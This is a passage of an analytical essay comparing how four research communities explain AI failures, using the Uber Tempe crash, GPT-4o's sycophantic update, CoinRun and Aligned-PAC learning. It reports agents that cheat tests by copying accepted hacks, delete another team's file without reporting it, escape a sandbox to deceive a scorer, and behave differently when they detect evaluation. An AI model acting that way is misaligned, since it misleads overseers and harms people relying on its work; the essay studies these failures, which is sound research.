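Some of this behavior may also not be specification gaming. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That could be a trick to complete the task or just carelessness, and in the 2016 paper's terms it would probably be a side effect.

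Other groups define and detect cheating differently. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as cheating any action that goes outside the permitted scope of a task or that the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to search records of agents' actions, and treats the results as lower bounds because the search may miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable judges. He therefore builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Because the groups' methods differ so much, it makes little sense to compare their rates.

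*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

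The agents' tendency to imitate teammates explains these figures at least as well as a goal of having their own work accepted does. Most of the agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which an agent concerned only with acceptance should have avoided.

### Is "goal" the right word?

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a broader version of this objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. In one famous case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that many of Nim's signs were copied from his teachers or prompted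 by them.

A transcript in which a model writes about pleasing its grader can mislead people in a similar way, because it is vivid and someone probably chose it from thousands of duller ones. Højmark and colleagues label their own example transcripts "cherry-picked".

One reply is that a goal is only a description that helps to predict behavior. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require a system to have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. This answers the charge of reading human feelings into machines, but it also means that the description should predict something a simpler one would not. Gopher's supposed goal does poorly by this standard, because the simpler description "it copies the pattern in the examples" would also predict that Gopher asks an unnecessary question.

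The CoinRun experiment gives better evidence of an agent's goal. In ordinary levels, an agent whose goal is to move right behaves like one whose goal is to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, as we would expect if its goal were to move right rather than to reach the wall.

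However, the same experiment makes it harder to say what goal the agent had. The agent had two learned parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin. "Move right" predicts the agent's movements very well, but it does not describe an aim shared by both parts.

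The best answer to the complaint about anecdotes is a controlled experiment. Højmark and colleagues changed one belief, ran about 300 trials in each condition of the honesty test, and checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The ape researchers couldn't do a similar check because they had no animal known to use language. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as a tendency in particular situations rather than a fixed trait, which is a weaker claim than "the model wants reward" and fits their evidence better.

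### Organizations and the people affected

Raji and Dobbe argue that the field's concepts miss much of what causes real accidents, even when those concepts seem to fit. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was distracted by a phone. An alignment researcher might describe this as a system acting without supervision. But Uber's managers could check on operators after the fact, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they rarely did. The board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

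Raji and Dobbe find a similar problem in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The driver could have overridden Autopilot, so in one sense the safeguard worked. But he had come to rely on the automation too much to react in time, and the car did too little to keep him engaged.

They also object to using the designer's intention as the standard. They cite the Netflix Prize, a contest that used customers' viewing records to improve the company's recommendations. Customers sued over their privacy, which better recommendations did not address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar standard, calling a model misaligned when its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. By that definition, a system that harms people exactly as its developer intended is not misaligned.

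Raji and Dobbe's cases show convincingly that organizations matter, but they are weaker evidence against research on unintended goals. The cases cover three of the problems from the 2016 paper, but not reward hacking, and they date from 2018 or earlier, well before companies began releasing agents that can search for ways to cheat a test.

Alignment research can be defended as deliberately narrow. The Google DeepMind plan sets aside harms for which no single person or system is at fault, because they require new norms or institutions. It also leaves out mistakes, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should handle them. This division of work is reasonable, but the problems overlap. The plan's second line of defense is to monitor a possibly misaligned model and restrict its access, and those measures depend on people using them, whereas Uber had a way to monitor its operators but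 rarely used it.

### Waiting for accidents

Raji and Dobbe want researchers to develop safeguards from real cases, because a theory can be wrong about how people build and use a system. But some harms may be impossible to undo. Shah and colleagues argue in their 2025 plan that people cannot wait to see harm on a scale that affects humanity before deciding how to prevent it, and will have to prepare before they have clear evidence that AI is capable of causing it.

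A small experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how an agent can learn from failure too late. The agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While it was unskilled, getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In versions where a cleared forest could not grow back, the agent cut down every tree, so later learning could not help.

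The argument is a good reason to start early, but it does not establish which dangers are likely, so it could be used to justify preparing for almost any disaster. The Google DeepMind plan guards against this by focusing on capabilities that researchers can already see how to reach and leaving more speculative risks for later. It also assumes that AI will improve without very large jumps, which would let researchers test their safeguards on weaker systems first.

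If that assumption is right, alignment researchers can learn from smaller accidents as well as from theory. Faisal describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

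## Is a misaligned goal a separate kind of failure?

The other three communities can each describe a misaligned goal without using the word "goal". A requirements engineer can say that the system violates a requirement, a machine learning researcher can say that it failed to generalize, and a safety engineer can say that it presents an uncontrolled hazard. If any of these descriptions were complete, alignment researchers would be studying a familiar kind of failure under a new name.

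### As an unmet requirement

Bennaceur and colleagues take this view openly, writing that the relation D, S ⊨ R "captures alignment" between what stakeholders require and what a system does. A failure is then a counterexample, a situation that the stated assumptions allow but in which the system breaks a requirement.

Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion by comparing definitions. She cites a definition of value alignment as designing AI systems so that their goals and behavior match human values throughout their operation. A system requirement expresses what a system should do to satisfy someone's intent or needs. She argues that because intentions and needs are human values, value alignment is one type of system requirement.

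This argument has a gap. If people's needs are among their values, meeting those needs may be only part of matching their values. Most people value not being hit by a car, whether or not anyone consulted them about its design. The conclusion still holds if "requirement" covers everything that anyone affected by the system wants from it, as many requirements engineers would like it to.

Khlaaf uses the reduction to argue that alignment is not enough for safety. In her example, a self-driving car changes lanes before a turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. If a car in the next lane is approaching from behind, 20 kilometers per hour faster, and its driver takes a second to react, the gap has to be at least about 13 meters.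 If the self-driving car pulls into a gap of 8 meters, it does what its passenger asked but breaks the safety requirement.

The alignment researcher's reply, that the passenger also intended to harm nobody, is logically valid. Khlaaf anticipates it and answers that even a system specified to prevent harm needs risk assessment and extra oversight, because complex systems cause harm in ways that well-meaning designers do not foresee.

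Her answer is convincing as advice. An instruction to do no harm does not contain the figure of 2 meters per second squared. It also cannot replace a decision about how much risk is tolerable, since a car that must never put anyone at any risk could not drive at all. Her own safety requirement protects only road users traveling at legal speeds, so a car could satisfy both requirements and still pull out in front of a speeding motorcyclist.

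Calling a misaligned goal an unmet requirement is accurate, but it doesn't help a developer distinguish it from failures that need a different fix. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin violated the requirement to collect it, but so would an agent that fell into a pit on the way. The first agent needs training levels that place the coin away from the wall, while the second needs more skill. The description is more useful for specification gaming, where the designers rewarded the wrong thing, because comparing the reward with the requirements may reveal the mistake before training begins.

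### As a failure to generalize

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes to "reduce alignment to generalization". Ordinary learning theory studies whether a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new examples scored in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua study whether a model that satisfies its training requirements will also satisfy requirements that were not used in training. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, after the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees of ordinary learning theory.

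Each requirement in the framework has three parts.

- **A loss**, ℓ, scores the model's behavior in one situation.
- **A data distribution**, P, determines which situations the requirement covers and how often each occurs.
- **A threshold**, τ, is the highest average loss that is acceptable.

(The paper calls each of these requirements a "proxy", because it measures only one aspect of what people want, and writes D for the data distribution.) A further distribution, T, determines how likely each requirement is to be drawn. The aim is to find a model f that minimizes

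Pr [ average of ℓ(f, x) over situations x from P > τ ], for a requirement (ℓ, P, τ) drawn from T

This is the probability that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement.

Their main example is a car that learns to drive by imitating people. On a wide road, some drivers keep slightly left and others slightly right, so a model can lower its loss by predicting these harmless differences more accurately. As in the earlier example of a million video frames, rare hazards hardly affect the average loss. The model also learns some bad habits from people, such as rolling through stop signs. The invented figures below show how separate requirements change the choice between two models, if all three are equally likely.

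| | Highest acceptable loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate drivers on ordinary roads | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Stop fully at stop signs | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Avoid collisions in hazardous scenes | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Average loss | | 0.085 | 0.0985 |
| Requirements violated | | 1 of 3 | none |

Model A has the lower average loss because it imitates drivers better. Model B scores better under the new objective because exceeding a requirement doesn't improve a model's score.

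The paper's Theorem 1 can be used to check whether a finished model's success extends beyond its training requirements. Instead of pass or fail, each requirement gets a smoother score, which is zero if the model meets the requirement and otherwise the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over all the requirements in T minus the average score over the training requirements. A large positive gap means that the model does much worse across T than on the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also did well on the training requirements.

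To estimate the gap, an evaluator draws N requirements from T and tests the model on k fresh examples of each. The evaluator then does the same with N draws from the training requirements and subtracts one average from the other. The estimate will be within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3,506 requirements and 10 examples of each. The two estimates together use 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Only the 3,506 requirements drawn from T have to be new, because the other estimate reuses the training requirements with new examples.

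Each estimate has two sources of error, each contributing up to 0.025: the drawn requirements may be unrepresentative, and ten examples measure each loss only roughly. The second error makes the model look worse on average. If a model's true loss equals a threshold, its measured loss will exceed the threshold in some samples by chance, and samples below the threshold can't offset this because the lowest possible score is zero.

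An accuracy of 0.1 is fairly coarse, because squaring makes moderate violations much smaller. A model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average score of only 0.09. Model A's collision rate is 50 times the limit, yet it adds less than 0.001 to the average. Making the estimate ten times as accurate would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that needs fewer examples, with the number growing with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. But they prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of requirements that grows with 1/ε².

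Their pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. It draws 60 requirements at random and tests each with 35 examples, for 2,100 examples in total. A model that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, one failed requirement ends the test without a certificate, and a model that only just meets its thresholds may fail by bad luck.

All these results assume that someone can draw requirements at random from a collection that represents what people want. The earlier road-scene experiment had 243 written rules, easily enough for the test that needs fewer requirements. But researchers wrote down rules they thought of rather than drawing them at random from everything people want of a car. If the collection has no requirements about children, none will appear even in 3,506 draws. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that many near-duplicates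 could leave important matters out, and that the probabilities in T determine how much each requirement counts. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, though it might share blind spots with the model it is helping to test.

The reduction therefore depends on the work of requirements engineers. Theorem 1 applies to a model that developers fixed before the test, so if they use the results to improve it, they need fresh requirements for the next test. The reduction's hardest question, how many training requirements would make a model satisfy the rest, is still open. For large neural networks, theorists can't yet answer that question usefully even for ordinary examples, so an answer for requirements may be a long way off.

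The framework can still detect failures caused by misaligned goals. A requirement to reach the coin when it was somewhere else would have exposed the CoinRun agent's failure, without anyone having to decide whether the agent "wanted" to reach the wall. But the score doesn't distinguish a system that breaks down from one that competently does something else. If both exceed the same threshold by the same amount, they get the same score, although the competent one may be able to do far more damage. Evaluators could add requirements that measure that damage, if they knew what kind to look for.

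### As a hazard

Much alignment research already looks like safety engineering, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the comparison adds nothing if the two fields share only the aim of preventing harm. They therefore consider the stricter view that only work using safety engineers' methods counts.

They object that this would exclude much work that aims to prevent harm, such as theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to gather resources whatever their goals, philosophical work on what AI should be aligned with, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. Defining the field by its methods therefore conflicts with defining it by the prevention of harm.

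Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the second definition, partly because they think adopting it would reduce harm more. They imagine one research community that chooses projects solely by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and another that uses the same criterion but considers only engineering projects. The example almost guarantees that the first community does better, because it has the same aim and more options. Real funders, however, can't know in advance how much harm a project will prevent, and a shared method may help them judge.

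They also say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, which seems too strong. Leveson's control diagrams include pilots, managers and regulators, who have goals of their own and sometimes hide things, as people at Boeing did. A licensing rule could appear in such a diagram as one more control. The newer difficulty is that an AI agent gets its goals from training, and its developers may not know what those goals are.

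A safety engineer can still list "the model pursues the wrong goal" as a possible cause of a hazard and look for controls. This is useful and may be enough for many products. But listing the cause does not help anyone predict which wrong goals training will produce or how hard a system will work to get around the controls, which are the questions alignment researchers ask.

### Three meanings of alignment

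The answer also depends on what people mean by alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that the term covers at least three aims.

| Aim | What should be aligned | When it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behavior on particular tasks | The output falls short of the best possible one |
| Social judiciousness | A system in the setting where people use it | It creates or worsens undesirable social trends |
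| Takeover avoidance | What a very advanced system is trying to bring about | It pursues undesirable effects in the world |

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one aim can set back another. A video site's recommendation system may be reliable, in that it maximizes clicks as its developers intended, but also make its users addicted or politically polarized. Training a chatbot so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may please users but teach it to hide what it is doing. People who worry about misinformation want chatbots to invent fewer facts, but people who worry about an AI takeover might object to that improvement unless other safeguards came with it, because a more accurate model might also be better at deceiving its overseers.

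The recommendation system is the best of these examples and is enough to show that the aims sometimes conflict. The example about invented facts is weaker because it relies on a link between accuracy and deception, which Jha and colleagues did not measure but list as a question for future research. By the same reasoning, almost any improvement in a model's abilities would count against takeover avoidance. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, can serve several aims at once.

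These different meanings help explain why the reductions seem obvious to some people and wrong to others. If alignment means task reliability, every mistake is a misalignment, and requirements engineers and machine learning researchers already have most of the concepts they need. Khlaaf's lane change and the addictive recommendation system cause harm while doing what someone asked, so they suit an analysis that starts from the harm. If alignment means avoiding takeover, it is harder to reduce, because the system might have a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it.

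### When behavior depends on being tested

A much less dramatic system could raise the same difficulty if it behaved differently in tests. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that passing a finite set of tests does not establish a model's goal if the model can pick up signs that it is being tested and its behavior can depend on them. Models with different goals could behave identically in every test.

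The paper illustrates this with three agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. All three pass every test, but every test layout has guardrails, and only half of the layouts in actual use do. The first agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The second relies on the guardrails and blunders when they are missing. The third has the goal of saving steps, and takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are absent.

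The theorem is almost true by assumption, since it supposes that some models agree in the tests and differ elsewhere. That is possible with any finite test, as with the copies of one network that tied on ImageNet but differed on pixelated images. Santos-Grueiro also says that tests alone cannot distinguish the blundering agent, which fails to generalize in the ordinary way, from the one that takes the shortcut. The difference appears when developers try to fix them. Practice without guardrails should help the blundering agent. It may also stop the other agent from taking shortcuts, or that agent may learn to rely on another sign that it is being tested.

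Santos-Grueiro also derives a more hopeful result. The less a model's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested, the less its behavior can differ between tests and real use. Developers could therefore make their tests more realistic, but newer models seem to be getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. The models judged partly by style. All of them rated conversations written by one Claude model as more like real use, and the researchers had to correct for this.

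*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats whether a model recognizes a test and whether it acts on that recognition as separate questions. Evidence on the second question is more limited. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small experiment using a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls these findings very tentative, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint about what the tester wanted, which might also have led a person to behave better.

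*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined internal signals during automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked a specific choice Mythos made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behavior, so it is unclear whether the model behaved better, worse or just differently.

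The other three communities can still describe a system like this. A requirements engineer can write a requirement that it behave the same whether or not it classifies its situation as a test, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude already include this. But an ordinary test cannot show that the system complies. In Aligned-PAC learning, the evaluator can draw thousands of new requirements, but the guarantee covers only the model's behavior under evaluation if the model can detect that it is being evaluated on them.

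Safety engineers have encountered the problem before. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. People had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and question the engineers. A learned model might also come to behave differently during tests, without anyone having programmed it to or knowing that it does.

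A misaligned goal is therefore a separate kind of failure mainly because finding it takes different evidence. When a model behaves differently under test, researchers have to look beyond its test results, for example inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing internal signals linked to being tested also changed the model's safety-related behavior. Such experiments can show that recognizing a test affects what a model does, but not yet whether the model is merely fragile, like the agent that needed guardrails, or pursuing something its developers never intended.

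## How would each community explain the same failure?

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. Raji and Dobbe cite it in their critique of alignment research. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either system recognized tests and behaved differently during them, so all four communities can work from ordinary evidence. The investigators made some of the diagnoses below. The rest, marked as such in the tables, are reconstructions of what a member of each community would probably say.

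### What happened in Tempe

The facts come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency's investigators had the car's logs, video from inside and outside the car, and records of what the operator's phone was playing.

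Shortly before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving system, was approaching at 44 miles (71 kilometers) per hour. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
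|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
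| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a "goal" presumed for each type of object. It normally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, for example, and that an unknown object, which had no goal, would stay where it was. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane.

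At 1.2 seconds the system predicted a collision, but it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to act. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

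The car was going 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. The one-second delay probably mattered less than one might expect. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would still have left the car going 30 to 35 miles per hour when it reached her.

Other safeguards were missing. The Volvo had a factory-fitted braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the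 crash.

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then removed one and gave the remaining operator a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and inadequate protection against operators relying on the automation. It attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

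### Four explanations of the crash

| Community | Diagnosis | Repair | Who made the diagnosis | What it passes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineers | The design assumed that people cross at crosswalks and that the operator is watching | Require the system to expect crossings anywhere; check both assumptions | The NTSB found the facts; calling them false assumptions is a reconstruction | Why the classification kept changing |
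| Safety engineers | Uber removed safeguards without replacing them and did not manage the risk | Restore factory braking and the second operator; monitor attention; create a safety department | The NTSB | Whether the car could ever manage without an operator |
| Machine learning researchers | The classifier failed on a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night | Train and test on more cases like this | The NTSB reported the misclassification; blaming the training data is a reconstruction | The braking rules, the disabled factory system and the operator |
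| Alignment researchers | Developers put avoiding false alarms ahead of avoiding collisions | Change that priority; make human oversight more effective | Reconstruction | That people wrote the braking rule and the system followed it |

A requirements engineer would probably start with the fact that the software's designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had good evidence that people do this. Its operators practiced on a closed course with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and they told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. So the people who trained the operators knew about jaywalking. On this view, an important repair would be a way to pass on what operators see on the road to the people who write the specification.

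After the crash, Uber changed the specification so that the system could expect a pedestrian to cross anywhere. The city of Tempe instead tried to make the assumption hold more often. It put rocks in place of a decorative brick pattern on the median, which had looked like a path, and added more signs telling people to use the crosswalk. Either change helps restore the relation D, S ⊨ R, though rocks on one median don't affect where pedestrians cross other roads.

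The NTSB is not quite consistent about how much the missing requirement explains. It writes in one passage that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. In another, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking, which better fits the design the agency describes. The missing requirement also explains the misclassification only if the first account is right. Otherwise the classifier failed for some other reason, and a rule about jaywalking pedestrians would have been little use while the system classified Herzberg as a bicycle.

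A machine learning researcher would look for that other reason. Perhaps the training data contained few people pushing bicycles at night. To find out, the researcher would need to know what the data contained and how often the classifier made this mistake. The NTSB treated such mistakes as normal in a system under development and concentrated on other questions.

Uber's good record would not have revealed the problem. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. An average over so many trips gives little information about rare hazards, as with the million frames of driving video.

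*Blind Spot*, an article in a machine learning newsletter, also stresses that the system reset its tracking each time its classification of Herzberg changed. If it had kept its record of her positions, it might have predicted her path across the road even without classifying her correctly. Resetting the tracking was a decision about how to use the classifier's output, so more training data would have helped only by making the classifications steadier.

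The NTSB explained the crash as a safety engineer would. Its investigators expected an experimental system to misclassify things, so they asked why nothing stopped such a mistake from killing someone. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the car's factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the British organization Thatcham Research got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

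This explanation is weakest in its choice of probable cause. The NTSB says that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and that they tend to get worse at it as failures become rarer. If so, Uber should have expected distraction. It checked on operators infrequently, but caught 18 people breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. An analyst using Leveson's methods might therefore give more weight to the decision to remove the second operator. The NTSB can reply that few people stream a television show while supervising a car, and that this operator knew the rules. Both points are fair, but only Uber could have changed how all of its cars were supervised.

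Restoring the second operator makes testing safer, but a commercial driverless car has no operator, so its software would still have to avoid hitting someone like Herzberg.

The alignment researcher's explanation fits this failure least well. The "goals" in Uber's software were guesses about where other road users were heading, not objectives of the system. The rule that delayed braking does resemble a badly chosen objective, because Uber sacrificed braking in real emergencies to reduce false alarms. But people wrote that rule, and nothing suggests that the system learned to exploit it. The Google DeepMind plan's definition of misalignment also requires the harm to be against the developers' intent. That is unclear here, because they did not intend anyone to die but did intend the car to withhold hard braking in a case like this one.

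Alignment researchers have more to say about how people supervise automated systems, but safety engineers studied the problem first. The NTSB cites research on it from air traffic control and factory monitoring. The clearest case of specification gaming in the NTSB's report involves companies rather than cars. California required developers to report how often their systems disengaged, and critics warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations.

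Any one of three of these repairs might have prevented the death on its own. The factory braking system probably would have, and so would an attentive operator. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its revised software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is the weakest of the three results, because Uber ran the simulation itself after studying the crash. Since each community can point to a repair that might have worked, doing so is not enough to show whose diagnosis is best.

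Uber's system would start only on routes that the company had mapped, but this limit did not protect against conditions on those routes that the design did not cover. Waymo's driverless cars had a similar problem with freeway construction zones in 2026. After the cars entered such zones at least 13 times that spring, Waymo updated its software, but three cars drove into another closure on November 5, and California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo's filing with NHTSA about the spring incidents, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says that the cars failed to recognize the zones, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A machine learning researcher would favor the first explanation, and a requirements engineer would favor the second.

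### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the withdrawn update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with much more detail. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user. The updated model did this by flattering people, but also by confirming their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

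OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its second account, OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

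The two accounts differ slightly. The earlier one says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The later one calls its explanation an "early assessment" and blames several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and newer data.

Before launch, the new model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in a live A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem during their hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and it decided to launch, which it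 later described as "the wrong call".

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Tempe. OpenAI investigated itself, and its accounts omit the test scores, the weights for the reward signals and how many testers were uneasy. Outsiders can check little beyond whether the company's explanation is plausible.

### Four explanations of the flattery

| Community | Diagnosis | Repair | Who made the diagnosis | What it passes over |
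|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineers | A written principle discouraged sycophancy, but nobody turned it into a condition for launch | Define unacceptable flattery; test for it; find out how people now use the product | OpenAI reported the facts; the requirements reading is a reconstruction | How training produced the flattery |
| Safety engineers | The launch process had no control that could stop this kind of behavior | Let behavior problems block a launch; release in stages; keep a way to undo an update | OpenAI, though not in terms of hazards | How often the behavior harmed anyone |
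| Machine learning researchers | The tests were too narrow, and separate tests missed the combined effect of several changes | Broaden the tests; retrain with one change left out at a time | OpenAI, apart from the retraining, which is a reconstruction | The decision to launch despite the testers' unease |
| Alignment researchers | Training rewarded users' approval in place of real help | Change the reward signals and their weights | OpenAI, though calling it specification gaming is a reconstruction | The same decision, and who had the authority to make it |

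Alignment researchers can explain this failure most easily. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a helpful answer, and a model can earn more of them by agreeing with people. OpenAI did not publish the rewards, but the model did well in the live test, which suggests that it was good at winning approval. That points to specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

Saying that the model wanted approval goes too far, because training could have made agreeable answers more common without giving the model a general aim of pleasing people. Researchers could try to distinguish these two possibilities with an experiment like the one on o3, by changing what a model believes about its users' preferences and checking whether its answers change to match. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes such an experiment.

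In its earlier account, OpenAI promised to address the failure by giving long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when people regret bad advice after a few weeks, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, because someone may be happy for years with an adviser who never disagrees.

The usual diagnosis among machine learning researchers, a failure to generalize, fits this case awkwardly because the model did well by OpenAI's measures in a live test with real people asking new questions. The problem was that its ability to win approval did generalize from training to use. A better version of the diagnosis starts from OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A flattering answer may seem pleasant in a short trial but become harmful after weeks of personal conversations, which the trial would not have covered.

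Machine learning researchers would also want to know which change was responsible. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and then combined them. Retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, could show whether the thumbs-up signal caused the problem by itself or only in combination with the others. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the same newsletter as *Blind Spot*, instead attributes the problem to lapses in quality control while OpenAI was aligning the model. A safety engineer might have given the same explanation, so a publication doesn't always explain failures the way its community usually does.

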